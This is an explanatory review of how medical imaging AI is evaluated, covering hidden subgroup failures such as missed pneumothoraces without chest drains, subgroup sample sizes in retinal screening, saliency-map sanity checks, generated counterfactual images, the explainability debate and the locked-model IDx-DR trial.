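Oakden-Rayner and colleagues first reproduced the problem with everyday pictures. They used CIFAR-100, a public set of 60,000 images in 20 broad categories, each made up of five narrower ones. They trained a network to recognize only the broad categories, then measured its accuracy on each narrow one. In the worst cases, accuracy was more than 30 percentage points lower on a narrow category than on the broad one containing it. When they removed three quarters of the dolphins from the training data, accuracy fell from 78% to 64% on dolphins, but only from 69% to 65% on marine mammals as a whole.

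They then examined three sets of X-rays. One network detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.994 and a sensitivity of 98.1%, but its sensitivity was only 90.0% for the 38 subtle fractures. Another sorted limb X-rays into normal and abnormal with an overall AUC of 0.91. Its AUC was 0.98 for metal implants, which are obvious on an X-ray, but 0.76 for worn joints, partly because the original labels had marked only 60% of worn joints as abnormal.

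The third set produced the most worrying result. It contained 112,120 chest X-rays, and the network's tasks included detecting pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the air trapped around the lung. The network's AUC for pneumothorax was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. At a cut-off with 50% specificity, it missed 1% of the cases with a drain and 15% of those without one.

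A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis and is in much less danger. An untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, so patients without drains most need an alert. But 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, so a hospital that looked only at the overall result could have bought a tool that worked best on patients who no longer needed it.

The drain may not explain the whole gap. Small, untreated pneumothoraces are faint, and radiologists often miss them too, so even a network that ignored drains would probably do worse on these patients.

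### Three ways to find a subgroup

Experts can list the important subgroups in advance and label every test case by subgroup, as a radiologist did for the hip fractures. A professional body could set a standard list for all developers to report on. But the list will miss any subgroup that nobody thought of, and a new treatment can make it out of date.

Checking results by subgroup also requires good patient records. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of FDA-approved AI devices which found that patients' race or ethnicity was reported for fewer than 4% of devices and age groups for fewer than 19%. *Artificial Intelligence Software for Diabetic Eye Screening* (2023) describes a subgroup test on photographs from EyePACS, the US screening service, whose patient records had missing data and impossible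 values.

An auditor can also look through the model's errors for a pattern instead of starting with a list. A radiologist discovered the drain problem this way, after noticing that many missed pneumothoraces had no drain. This takes less labelling, but the auditor has to recognise the pattern, and a rare subgroup may produce only two or three errors. The auditor also has to look at the cases the model got right. If 70% of the missed patients are over 60, that suggests a problem with older patients only if the share is lower among the patients the model detected.

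Software can also search for subgroups by clustering images that produce similar internal features in the model. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted the cases of each condition into two to five clusters and compared the clusters' error rates. For pneumothorax, 17% of the cases in the high-error cluster had a drain, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster, so clustering largely separated cases with and without drains, even though it used no drain labels. It did not separate out cases with worn joints, which made up 12% of one cluster and 8% of the other.

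Bissoto and colleagues tested a newer version of the method on 223,228 chest X-rays, using a model that detects enlarged hearts. They clustered the images by combining the model's scores with features from a separate, general-purpose image model. They formed the clusters on one part of the data and measured performance on another, which reduces the risk of mistaking a chance result for a real failure. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the 15 clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups based on recorded facts such as age, sex and race. In one cluster, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts. Some clusters did not match any recorded fact.

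Part of this spread comes from the method. Because the clustering uses the model's scores, it tends to put high-scoring patients together. If nearly everyone in a cluster scores above the cut-off, the model will have high sensitivity and low specificity there, whatever else the patients have in common. One cluster had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. It was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from that of the other patients. The clusters are therefore best used to decide where to look for a problem.

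At least one cluster did lead to a real feature. Many patients in the second-worst cluster had pacemakers. When the researchers retrained the model to do better on that cluster, the model's balanced accuracy on a small set of pacemaker images rose from 70.0% to 73.2%.

### A chest X-ray model without the problem

In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021), including Oakden-Rayner, tested a commercial chest X-ray model trained to detect 124 findings, including chest drains. Three specialist radiologists labelled 2,557 examinations, with access to each patient's earlier and later scans.

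The model had an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax, and 0.986 among patients without a drain. The researchers also checked patients without fractures, patients without air under the skin, and patients who were not upright. The AUC fell most in the last group, to 0.968, but the drop was well below the 0.05 that the researchers had defined as clinically significant. For tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous kind that pushes the heart and nearby structures to one side, the AUC was at least 0.995 in every group.

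Seah and colleagues think the detailed labels helped. The training labels covered all of these features except the patient's position, which produced the largest drop. However, they did not train a model without the extra labels for comparison, and a pneumothorax is harder to see when the patient is lying down.

The model's maker funded the study and employed most of the researchers, and the test patients came from the same population as the training data. The 0.05 limit is also loose, because a model with an AUC of 0.981 ranks 1.9% of pairs wrongly, and a drop of 0.05 would more than triple that. But the result for patients without drains was much better than the limit required, so the study is good evidence that this model did not have the drain problem. It can't rule out failures in subgroups that the researchers did not list.

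### Subgroups in retinal screening

Disease severity is an obvious place to start looking for hidden failures in a retinal model. *Ocular Factors Affecting AI Diagnosis in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening for Resource-Limited Regions* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested EVisionAI on 3,392 eyes in a rural Chinese county. Measured against ophthalmologists' grades of the same photographs, the system had a sensitivity of 90.6% for any retinopathy and a specificity of 99.0%. The table shows how often it was right for two stages of the disease.

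| Eyes | Early retinopathy | Sight-threatening retinopathy |
|---|---|---|
| No, mild or moderate tessellation | 289 of 362 (80%) | 180 of 184 (98%) |
| Severe tessellation | 17 of 28 (61%) | 11 of 11 (100%) |
| Clearer photographs | 256 of 326 (79%) | 153 of 154 (99%) |
| Least clear photographs | 50 of 65 (77%) | 38 of 41 (93%) |

In a tessellated eye, the vessels of the layer behind the retina show through, and a faint microaneurysm is easy to miss among them. The system did best on the most dangerous disease, the reverse of the pattern in the chest X-rays. It was weakest on early disease in severely tessellated eyes. There were only 28 such eyes, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 76%, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

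The two stages together give a sensitivity of about 85%, lower than the reported 90.6%. The errors counted at each stage may therefore include some eyes in which the system detected retinopathy but gave it the wrong grade.

Xue and colleagues also audited the errors and found that every sight-threatening case the system got wrong had severe degeneration of the vitreous, the gel that fills the eye. The degeneration either hid haemorrhages or was mistaken for exudates. This pattern is worth investigating, but it comes from only four or five eyes. They conclude that severe degeneration almost always leads to a wrong diagnosis, but to support that they would also need to count the eyes with severe degeneration that the system graded correctly.

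Eyes with cataracts can be missing entirely from the accuracy figures. In the Indian study *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025), human graders judged 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, and 21 of those had cataracts. The software rejected only four eyes, none with a cataract, so it gave a result for all 21. Nobody could check those results against the graders' because the graders had given none for these eyes. A slit-lamp examination might have provided a reference for some of the eyes.

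Two models that perform similarly overall can each do worse than the other on a different age group. *Understanding pre-training data effects in retinal foundation models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared a model pre-trained on 904,170 photographs from London with one pre-trained on the same number from Shanghai. People over 70 made up 52% of the London data and 4% of the Shanghai data. The two models did not differ significantly overall at detecting diabetic retinopathy in London patients. But in one comparison, the Shanghai model's AUC was 0.073 higher than the London model's among people under 40 and 0.047 lower among those over 70. The researchers found no consistent gaps by sex or ethnicity.

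Older eyes may also be harder to judge for people as well as software. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) reports that human graders correctly referred 99.4% of active proliferative cases in people under 30, compared with 91.7% in people aged 75 or over.

Retinal pigmentation varies between people and may affect image quality. Rudnicka and colleagues compare this to the errors that skin pigmentation causes in pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood. Ethnicity, which clinics often record, is only a rough guide to pigmentation. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score* offers a more direct measure. Its software removes the vessels and optic nerve from a photograph, averages the colour of what remains and converts it into a number. Researchers could use this number to compare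 a model's error rates in lightly and heavily pigmented retinas. However, the software accepted only 74,851 of 135,592 UK Biobank photographs, so the comparison would leave out many poor images.

A model can also miss one eye disease when the patient has a second. *Development of an Algorithm to Assist in the Diagnosis* (2025) describes a 78-year-old man who had both glaucoma and a blocked retinal vein. A model built to diagnose one disease at a time detected the blocked vein but gave a 99.99% probability that he did not have glaucoma. Retraining it with a limited number of eyes that had both conditions improved its performance.

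### Subgroups that nobody can see

People usually define subgroups by features they can see or have already recorded. This is a problem when testing models that detect things people can't see, because the patients a model fails on may look the same as everyone else.

Suppose OCT finds swelling in 1,000 eyes whose photographs all look normal. In 900 of them the fluid is in one layer of the retina, and a model detects 95%. In the other 100 it is in a deeper layer, and the model detects 30%. Overall sensitivity is 88.5%, with 115 misses. An ophthalmologist who audited the photographs would see only normal retinas among both the misses and the detections. But on the OCT scans, the deeper fluid would appear in 70 of the 115 misses (61%) and only 30 of the 885 detections (3%).

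Auditors need the scans twice, first to identify the errors and then to find out what the missed cases have in common. For other claims, the outside evidence could be a blood test or a later hospital record.

Clustering may not find such a subgroup either. If the model misses the deeper fluid because none of its internal features respond to it, clustering on those features will mix the affected eyes with healthy ones. Features from a different model, perhaps one trained on OCT scans, might separate them. Software can sometimes distinguish groups that people can't, as when networks identified race from maps of retinal vessels.

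When nobody can explain a cluster's high error rate, Bissoto and colleagues recommend referring its patients to a specialist and continuing to monitor the model's performance on them. If the model is judging something people cannot check by eye, the clinic should instead send these patients for an OCT scan or another independent measurement. It should also check the cluster's error rate on new patients, because a search through many clusters will find some that look bad by chance.

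### How many cases a subgroup needs

A model that has missed nobody in a subgroup may simply not have been tested on enough cases. If its true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the limit is about 3/*n*. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30. The table uses the exact formula for the smallest sample and the rule for the others.

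| Cases with no misses | Upper 95% limit on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 11 | 24% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

EVisionAI was right about all 11 severely tessellated eyes with sight-threatening disease, but its true error rate in such eyes could be as high as almost one in four. That upper limit would be higher if some of the eyes belonged to the same people, because they would not be independent cases. In *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026), an evaluation of 1,051 patients, the software also missed no referable case in any subgroup. But only five women had referable disease, so the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity in women extends down to 47.8%.

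One miss raises the upper limit to about 4.7/*n*. To show that a model misses fewer than 1% of cases in a subgroup, researchers would therefore need more than 300 cases with no misses, or more than 470 with one. In Xue and colleagues' study, 7.4% of people had sight-threatening retinopathy. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 4,050 people from the subgroup to find 300 cases, or about 40,500 people in total if the subgroup made up a tenth of all patients. Rudnicka and colleagues planned for 200,000 screening visits to estimate sensitivity for proliferative disease with similar precision in three ethnic groups.

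Small trials often find no significant difference between subgroups, but they can miss real differences. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (2026) reports no significant effect of age, sex or ethnicity in the first of its three trials. But the confidence interval for sensitivity in the whole trial ran from 83% to 97%, and the estimate for any one ethnic group would be even less certain. The trial could easily have missed a difference large enough to matter to patients.

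Predictions of future events are even harder to check by subgroup, because there are fewer cases. Poplin and colleagues' heart study had only 105 events, so a subgroup with a tenth of them would have about ten. A model that flagged all ten could still have a true miss rate of about one in four.

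## Showing people what the model sees

Once people know what to look for, they may be able to see a sign in a photograph that nobody could see before. Graders could then check a model's answers by eye. Predicting sex from retinal photographs is a convenient test of this idea because patients' records give the right answer, and ophthalmologists do no better than guessing while Poplin and colleagues' network had an AUC of 0.97.

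In 2021 a group of clinicians came close to that result without writing any code. They used an automated Google tool to design and train a network on UK Biobank photographs. The network had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of the test photographs correctly. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, its accuracy fell to 78.6%. Nearly all of the drop came from the 108 eyes with disease at or near the fovea, where its accuracy was 69.4%, compared with 85.4% in the other 144 eyes.

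The clinicians took this as a sign that the network uses the fovea. It may, but patients with a diseased fovea could also differ from the others in age or general health. Even if the network does use the fovea, knowing that would not help anyone tell a man's eye from a woman's, because it doesn't show what is different there.

### Saliency maps

Researchers often try to locate a signal with a heatmap, also called a saliency map. The simplest kind colours each pixel according to its gradient, which is how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Suppose a model calculates its score as 3*a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of two pixels. The gradient is 3 for the first pixel and 0.1 for the second, so the map colours the first more strongly.

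A real network has many layers, and methods differ in how they trace influence back through them. Grad-CAM stops at the last layer that still has a spatial layout, so the regions it highlights have blurry edges. Guided backpropagation continues to the individual pixels and discards negative influences on the way, which produces crisp outlines. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps from these two methods.

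A crisp map can look convincing even when it has little to do with the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a network's learned values with random numbers, layer by layer, starting at the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains the network should change a lot. In the other, they trained a new network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. If a method produces much the same map for this network as for a properly trained one, the map can't be explaining how the image relates to the label.

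Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM passed the test, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed as the researchers scrambled the network. Those maps looked like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model. In a retinal photograph, an edge detector would probably pick out the vessels and the rim of the optic disc. Heatmaps for sex prediction tend to highlight the same structures, so a map could look anatomically sensible without revealing anything about the network.

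The failures may partly reflect the choice of test images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes tests on pictures that each contained two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. But passing shows only that a map depends on the model, not that the map is correct. For most real images, nobody knows what the correct map would look like.

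### Looking for a shortcut that nobody suspects

Developers also use saliency maps to look for shortcuts, often without knowing what the shortcut might be. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether this works in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, they added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to one category of the training images as a shortcut. They counted a network as dependent on the shortcut only if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to the linked category.

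When the researchers knew about the tag and chose images that contained it, the maps highlighted it, but they tended to do so even for networks that ignored the tag. A developer who didn't suspect the tag might look only at images without it, and on those the maps did not reliably reveal the problem. The blur was hard to detect even when the researchers knew it was there.

They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend models that identify dog breeds. Participants who saw no explanation gave the models with a shortcut a median rating of 4 out of 5. Explanations lowered this to 3 among people who had not been warned about shortcuts, so they were warier but did not reject the models. Among those who had been warned, the median was still 3 with saliency maps and fell to 2 only with a tool that measures how much a model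 relies on a concept the user has named. Users can't use that tool to check for a shortcut they don't already suspect.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes another way to compare explanations from models with and without a shortcut, and argues that some methods may detect shortcuts that the user does not know about. This disagreement matters less for retinal photographs because a difference in colour or sharpness between two cameras affects the whole image. That makes it more like the blur, where the maps did worst, than the tag.

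### From heatmaps to measurements

Researchers can still use a doubtful heatmap as a source of ideas, provided they test the ideas on other data. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) did this for sex prediction. They first trained a network on 3,306 photographs of healthy eyes. Its AUC was modest but clearly better than guessing: 0.66 on test photographs from a public dataset and 0.73 on others from a hospital in Vancouver.

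Next, the researchers made Guided Grad-CAM maps to see what the network responded to. The maps highlighted the optic disc, the vessels and sometimes the fovea. They also used software to alter photographs so that the network's output became more strongly male or female. The "male" versions gained thick, tube-like structures and a sharper optic disc. The researchers turned these impressions into 14 specific hypotheses, such as that men's vessels have more branches.

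Without using the network, they then outlined the optic disc and vessels in 100 new photographs, measured each feature and compared men with women. They took nine hypotheses to a final test on another 400 photographs, with a statistical correction for testing several at once. The table shows the five that passed and two that failed. The effect size is the difference between the male and female averages divided by the spread within each sex.

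| Hypothesis | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men have more vessel junctions | 0.98 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Men have more vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Yes |
| The area around the optic disc is darker in men | 0.35 | 0.24 | Yes |
| Men have a greater total length of vessels | 0.79 | 0.21 | Yes |
| Vessels cover more of the upper quarter nearest the temple in men | 0.61 | 0.19 | Yes |
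| Men have a larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | No |
| Women have a larger vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | No |

Every effect shrank, most by more than half. This often happens when researchers pick the most promising results from a small sample, because some look promising only by luck. Without the final test, the larger optic disc would have counted as a discovery.

The five confirmed differences are weaker evidence than they first appear. Junctions, branches and total length all measure roughly the same thing, and two of the five differences only just passed the threshold for significance. The 500 photographs also seem to come from about 367 people, and repeat photographs of the same person make the results look more certain than they are. The selection of features was slightly irregular too, because ten passed the usual threshold in the first 100 photographs but the researchers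 retested only nine, leaving out vessel coverage in the macula.

Still, the design protects against a misleading heatmap. Guided Grad-CAM had failed the sanity checks five years earlier, but a bad map would only have led the researchers to measure features that turned out not to differ between men and women. The final test shows that men's and women's retinas differ in these ways, at least among these patients, but not that the network uses the differences. To show that it does, the researchers would have to change one feature in a photograph, leave the rest alone and see whether the network's prediction changed.

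### Teaching ophthalmologists to see the difference

Delavari and colleagues also tested whether people could learn the new features. They showed 26 ophthalmologists 100 pairs of photographs, each pair showing one male and one female eye, and asked them to choose the male one. The ophthalmologists were right 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. They then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the features and 50 practice pairs with the right answer shown after each. On a second test of 100 pairs without feedback, they were right 65.9% of the time.

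The researchers report an effect size of 2.63, which is the gain of 14.3 percentage points divided by the typical spread between participants, about 5.4 points. The effect size is large because the ophthalmologists all had similar scores, so it shows that the improvement was consistent. They still chose wrongly in about a third of pairs.

The AUC measures how often the male eye is correctly chosen from a pair, so the ophthalmologists' 65.9% is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.66. That matches the network's result on the public dataset and is below its 0.73 on the Vancouver photographs. The ophthalmologists may have learned most of what this small network could detect. But networks trained on far more photographs have reached 0.93 and 0.97, so the ophthalmologists still could not see most of the signal.

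It is also unclear how the ophthalmologists learned to do this. If the measurements follow bell curves, someone who always chose the eye with more vessel junctions would be right about 58% of the time. Combining all five features perfectly would give about 65% if they were unrelated, but they overlap, so the figure is probably closer to 60%. The ophthalmologists did slightly better than that. They may have picked up something else from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have been easy by chance, since 100 pairs is a small sample. A comparison group that practised with feedback but never saw the presentation would have helped to separate the effect of the explanation from that of practice.

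Experience with retinas made no difference. Thirty-one people who had never worked with retinal photographs improved from 52.0% to 66.2%. Delavari and colleagues compare this to sorting day-old chicks by sex, where novices can match professionals once someone points out the right feature.

More of the signal may be measurable. Yamashita and colleagues had earlier measured about 40 features that clinicians could already describe, and combined them to predict sex with 77.9% accuracy. They did not correct for the number of features, and with 40 tests about two would look significant by chance. Nobody has accounted for the rest of the signal. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a 2026 study, still describes the features behind the networks' predictions as elusive.

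An ophthalmologist with this training could not usefully check the best networks' classifications. If a network with an AUC of 0.97 classified an eye as male and the ophthalmologist thought it was female, the network would usually be right, so overruling it would add errors. People would have to learn much more of the signal before their review reduced errors.

### Changing one feature at a time

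Software can generate pairs of images that differ only in a feature that changes a model's answer. A pair can show that the vessels became wider, whereas a heatmap might only highlight them. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to eight prediction tasks using retinal photographs, photographs of the outside of the eye, and chest X-rays.

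The researchers trained a classifier for each task, then trained a second network, the generator, to compress each image into a set of numbers and rebuild it. Training penalised the generator if the rebuilt image looked different from the original or changed the classifier's output, so the generator had to preserve the details that the classifier relied on. The researchers then changed the numbers one at a time and kept those that most affected the classifier's output. They showed the resulting images to a panel that included doctors, engineers and social scientists. The table gives some of the panel's conclusions.

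| Prediction | Change that made it more likely | Panel's interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Smoker (retina) | Wider veins | Known link with smoking |
| High blood pressure (retina) | Narrower arteries | Known link |
| Male (retina) | More visible vessels in the layer behind the retina | Opposite of earlier findings, perhaps a peculiarity of the dataset |
| High blood sugar (outside of eye) | Paler edge of the eyelid | Possibly a sign of gland disease linked to diabetes |
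| Low haemoglobin (outside of eye) | Thicker eyeliner | Probably a confounder |
| Abnormal chest X-ray | Darker image | Possibly the portable machines used for sicker patients |

The eyeliner result is the clearest example of a likely shortcut. Low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age, and thicker eyeliner also made the classifier more likely to predict that the person was female. An ophthalmologist might not have thought of this connection, which is one reason to have a varied panel.

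Another result made sense only to people who knew where the photographs came from. A thicker pale ring around the cornea, which is common in older people, made the classifier less likely to predict high blood sugar, although blood sugar tends to rise with age. The photographs came from a screening programme that refers its sickest patients elsewhere, so the panel suggested that the older people who remained were unusually healthy.

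The panel could not settle the result for sex. It suggested that short-sightedness or pigmentation might differ between the male and female volunteers in UK Biobank, which supplied the photographs. In Lang and colleagues' images, more pigment was associated with women. More pigment usually makes the retina darker and hides the vessels behind it, so this finding is hard to reconcile with the darker area around the optic disc that Delavari and colleagues found in men. The two studies examined different populations and parts of the retina, so both could be right. Measuring pigmentation in a third group of men and women would be a better test than generating more images.

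A generated pair shows that a particular change affects the classifier's answer, at least in artificial images. It can't show why the change is linked to the condition in real patients, and Lang and colleagues present the panel's interpretations only as hypotheses. In some cases the experts could see the change but could not describe or explain it. The method also depends on how good the classifier is. The researchers aimed for an AUC of about 0.8 or more, but the classifiers for smoking and blood sugar reached only about 0.7.

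Newer generators produce more convincing images. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm* (2025) reports that eye experts could hardly tell its generated retinal images from real ones. That rules out crude artefacts, but a realistic image can still mislead people about what the model uses.

### Do doctors need an explanation?

Researchers disagree about whether doctors should have an explanation before they act on a model's output. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that doctors should rely on thorough validation instead. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out their case but defends the view that doctors should have an explanation.

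The critics argue that a heatmap shows a region but not what matters within it, so the doctor has to fill in the reason and tends to choose one that fits what they already believe. They also argue that an explanation produced afterwards is a separate approximation, which may not match the model's calculation. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", as quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. The critics also point out that doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, because trials have shown that the drugs work.

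Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that explanation can complement validation. Trials are slow and expensive, and their participants often differ from the patients a clinic sees. An explanation could expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial. They accept that people misread explanations, but point out that researchers still use significance tests even though people misread *p*-values.

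Much of the dispute comes down to what each kind of evidence can establish.

| Check | What a good result establishes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Validation on new patients | How often the model is right in that population | Why it is right, and whether that will hold elsewhere |
| Saliency map that passes the sanity checks | The map depends on what the model learned | What matters within the highlighted region |
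| Generated pair | A change that affects the model's answer | Whether the change reflects biology or circumstance |
| Measurement in new photographs | The groups differ in that feature | Whether the model uses it |
| Test of trained people | People can learn to see part of the signal | Whether the explanation or the practice taught them |

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Cinà and colleagues report that Ghassemi and colleagues accept explanations for studying a model's general behaviour and object only to using them for individual patients. Cinà and colleagues also concede that this objection has merit for images. A doctor can assess a highlighted blood sugar reading in a health record because its meaning is clear, but the meaning of a highlighted patch of retina is not. When the signal is invisible, the doctor can't even judge whether the patch is a plausible place for it.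 Ghassemi and colleagues therefore have the better case when the explanation is for a single retinal photograph.

Explanations are more useful for generating hypotheses that researchers can test without the model. In *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict sex from photographs of people with diabetic retinopathy. The heatmaps highlighted the macula in women, and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. The researchers suggest that women may be at higher risk of macular edema and men at higher risk of proliferative retinopathy. The maps are weak evidence because they were again made with Guided Grad-CAM, and the researchers say the hypothesis needs validation. Others could test it with patient records by comparing how often men and women with similar diabetes develop each condition.

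Holm's strongest argument is that patients need reasons to make their own choices. If a doctor recommends removing both of a woman's breasts because a validated model ranked that treatment highest, she would reasonably want to know why, and without a reason she can't weigh the advice against what matters to her. The same applies to someone deciding whether to take a statin because of a retinal photograph. But a misleading reason wouldn't help either of them decide, so their doctors would do better to tell them how often the model has been right about similar patients and admit that nobody knows what it detected.

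## Trials with a locked model and independent comparisons

A model's measured accuracy depends partly on how much freedom its developers had while testing it. They can run stored photographs through a model as often as they like. Suppose a company has ten versions of a model, each of which truly detects 82% of cases, and tests them all on 200 cases. Chance will push some measured sensitivities above 82% and others below. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best of the ten will score about 86% on average. A company that reported only that version would seem to have met a target of 85%.

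A trial can prevent this by fixing the model and the targets before anyone collects the data. A locked model is one that nobody may change, including its cut-off, once the test has begun. In a good trial, ordinary clinic staff also take the photographs, so the result reflects the blurred and badly aimed pictures that clinics produce. The researchers enrol people before they know how the photographs will turn out, so they have to account for everyone, including patients who might never have entered a stored dataset.

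### The IDx-DR trial

In 2018 IDx-DR became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician reading the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind that decision, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes at 10 US primary care sites. None had previously been diagnosed with retinopathy or had symptoms such as blurred vision.

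Each site chose operators from existing staff, who had to confirm that they had never photographed an eye. After four hours of training, they took two photographs of each eye. The software checked the image quality immediately and indicated whether another attempt was needed. After three failed attempts, the operator widened the patient's pupils with drops and could try three more times. About 65% of participants needed no retakes, and 24% needed drops.

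IDx, the company that made the system, paid for the trial, so the researchers needed to keep the company away from the results. An outside firm locked the software before the first patient arrived, held the images and outputs, and did all the maintenance. A second firm managed the data and monitored the sites. The clinic staff, the statisticians and the people who set the reference standard did not see the system's outputs, and nobody analysed the results before the trial ended.

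The reference standard came from a reading centre in Wisconsin that grades retinal photographs for many drug trials. Certified photographers took four stereo pairs of photographs of each eye, which gave readers some sense of depth and covered more than twice the area shown in the images that IDx-DR received. Three readers graded the photographs independently and the majority decided. The reading centre also checked OCT scans for swelling at the centre of the macula. A participant counted as a case if either eye had more than mild retinopathy or macular edema. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined eyes directly found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same grading scale.

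The main analysis defined a case from the photographs alone. For the worst case in the table, the researchers assumed that the system was wrong about all 40 people who had no completed grade from the reading centre.

| | Target | Result (95% confidence interval) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) | 80.7% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) | 89.8% |

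Both results exceeded their targets, but the formal test of success only required the lower ends of the confidence intervals to be above lower thresholds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The trial is strong evidence that the specificity exceeds its target, but the true sensitivity could be as low as 82%. To show with the same confidence that sensitivity was above 85%, the system would have had to detect about 90% of the 198 cases.

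The worst-case analysis is a useful safeguard, but it doesn't cover everyone. Eight of the 900 people did not complete the procedures. Another 33, ten of whom had the disease, had a grade from the reading centre but no result from IDx-DR because their photographs were too poor. If those ten count as missed, the system found 173 of 208 cases, or 83%. A clinic that sensibly sends everyone with a poor photograph to a specialist would find 183, or 88%.

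The people missing from the main analysis also differed from the rest. Nearly half of the 73 who completed the procedures but could not be analysed had a cloudy lens or one that nobody could grade, compared with a tenth of the others. Black participants made up 47% of this group and 28% of those analysed.

### Swelling that the photographs did not reveal

The OCT scans showed swelling at the centre of the macula in 19 participants. The reading centre had identified it from the stereo photographs in only six of them, while IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19.

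The two counts come from different tasks, so they don't show that the software detected swelling that expert readers could not see. The readers had to decide whether the macula was swollen. IDx-DR gives a single output for retinopathy and edema together, so it could flag a patient with a swollen macula because of haemorrhages elsewhere in the eye. This explanation is plausible because the system combines separate detectors for visible lesions such as microaneurysms, haemorrhages and exudates.

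A fair comparison would count how many of the 19 the readers would have referred for any reason. IDx-DR flagged 16 of the 19, far above its rate of 29% among all participants, but people with swelling are also likely to have other damage. The sample is also small, and the confidence interval runs from 60% to 97%. Varadarajan and colleagues' test in Bangkok is much better evidence about hidden swelling because their model and the specialists had the same task.

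Adding the OCT results to the definition of a case made little difference overall. Sensitivity was 85.9% and specificity stayed at 90.7%.

### Why sensitivity was 97% in the laboratory

An almost identical version of the system had reached a sensitivity of 97% on stored images. Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop to 87% in the trial. First, experts in the laboratory had set the reference standard from the same flat photographs that the software received, so missing disease outside the frame, or swelling without exudates, did not lower its measured sensitivity. Second, experienced photographers took the reference pictures in the trial, while clinic staff with four hours' training took the ones for IDx-DR. Third, the trial included everyone who enrolled, which made it less likely that the sample favored patients whose disease was easy to classify.

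The trial could not measure how much each of these contributed. A later trial by some of the same researchers shows how much the reference standard can matter. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) tested a successor to IDx-DR that uses one photograph per eye from a cheaper handheld camera. The researchers again locked the system, and its maker again paid for the trial. Experts at the Wisconsin centre graded each eye twice, once from the handheld photograph and once from wide stereo photographs and OCT. The main analysis covered 1,073 eyes.

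| Reader of the handheld photographs | Reference standard | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Experts reading the same photographs | 97.3% | 82.7% |
| AI system | Wide stereo photographs and OCT | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Experts | Wide stereo photographs and OCT | 67.2% | 99.8% |

The system gave the same answers in both comparisons. Its measured sensitivity fell by nearly 18 percentage points only because the better reference revealed disease that the experts could not find in the handheld photographs. A company that used the weaker reference could have truthfully reported a sensitivity of 97%.

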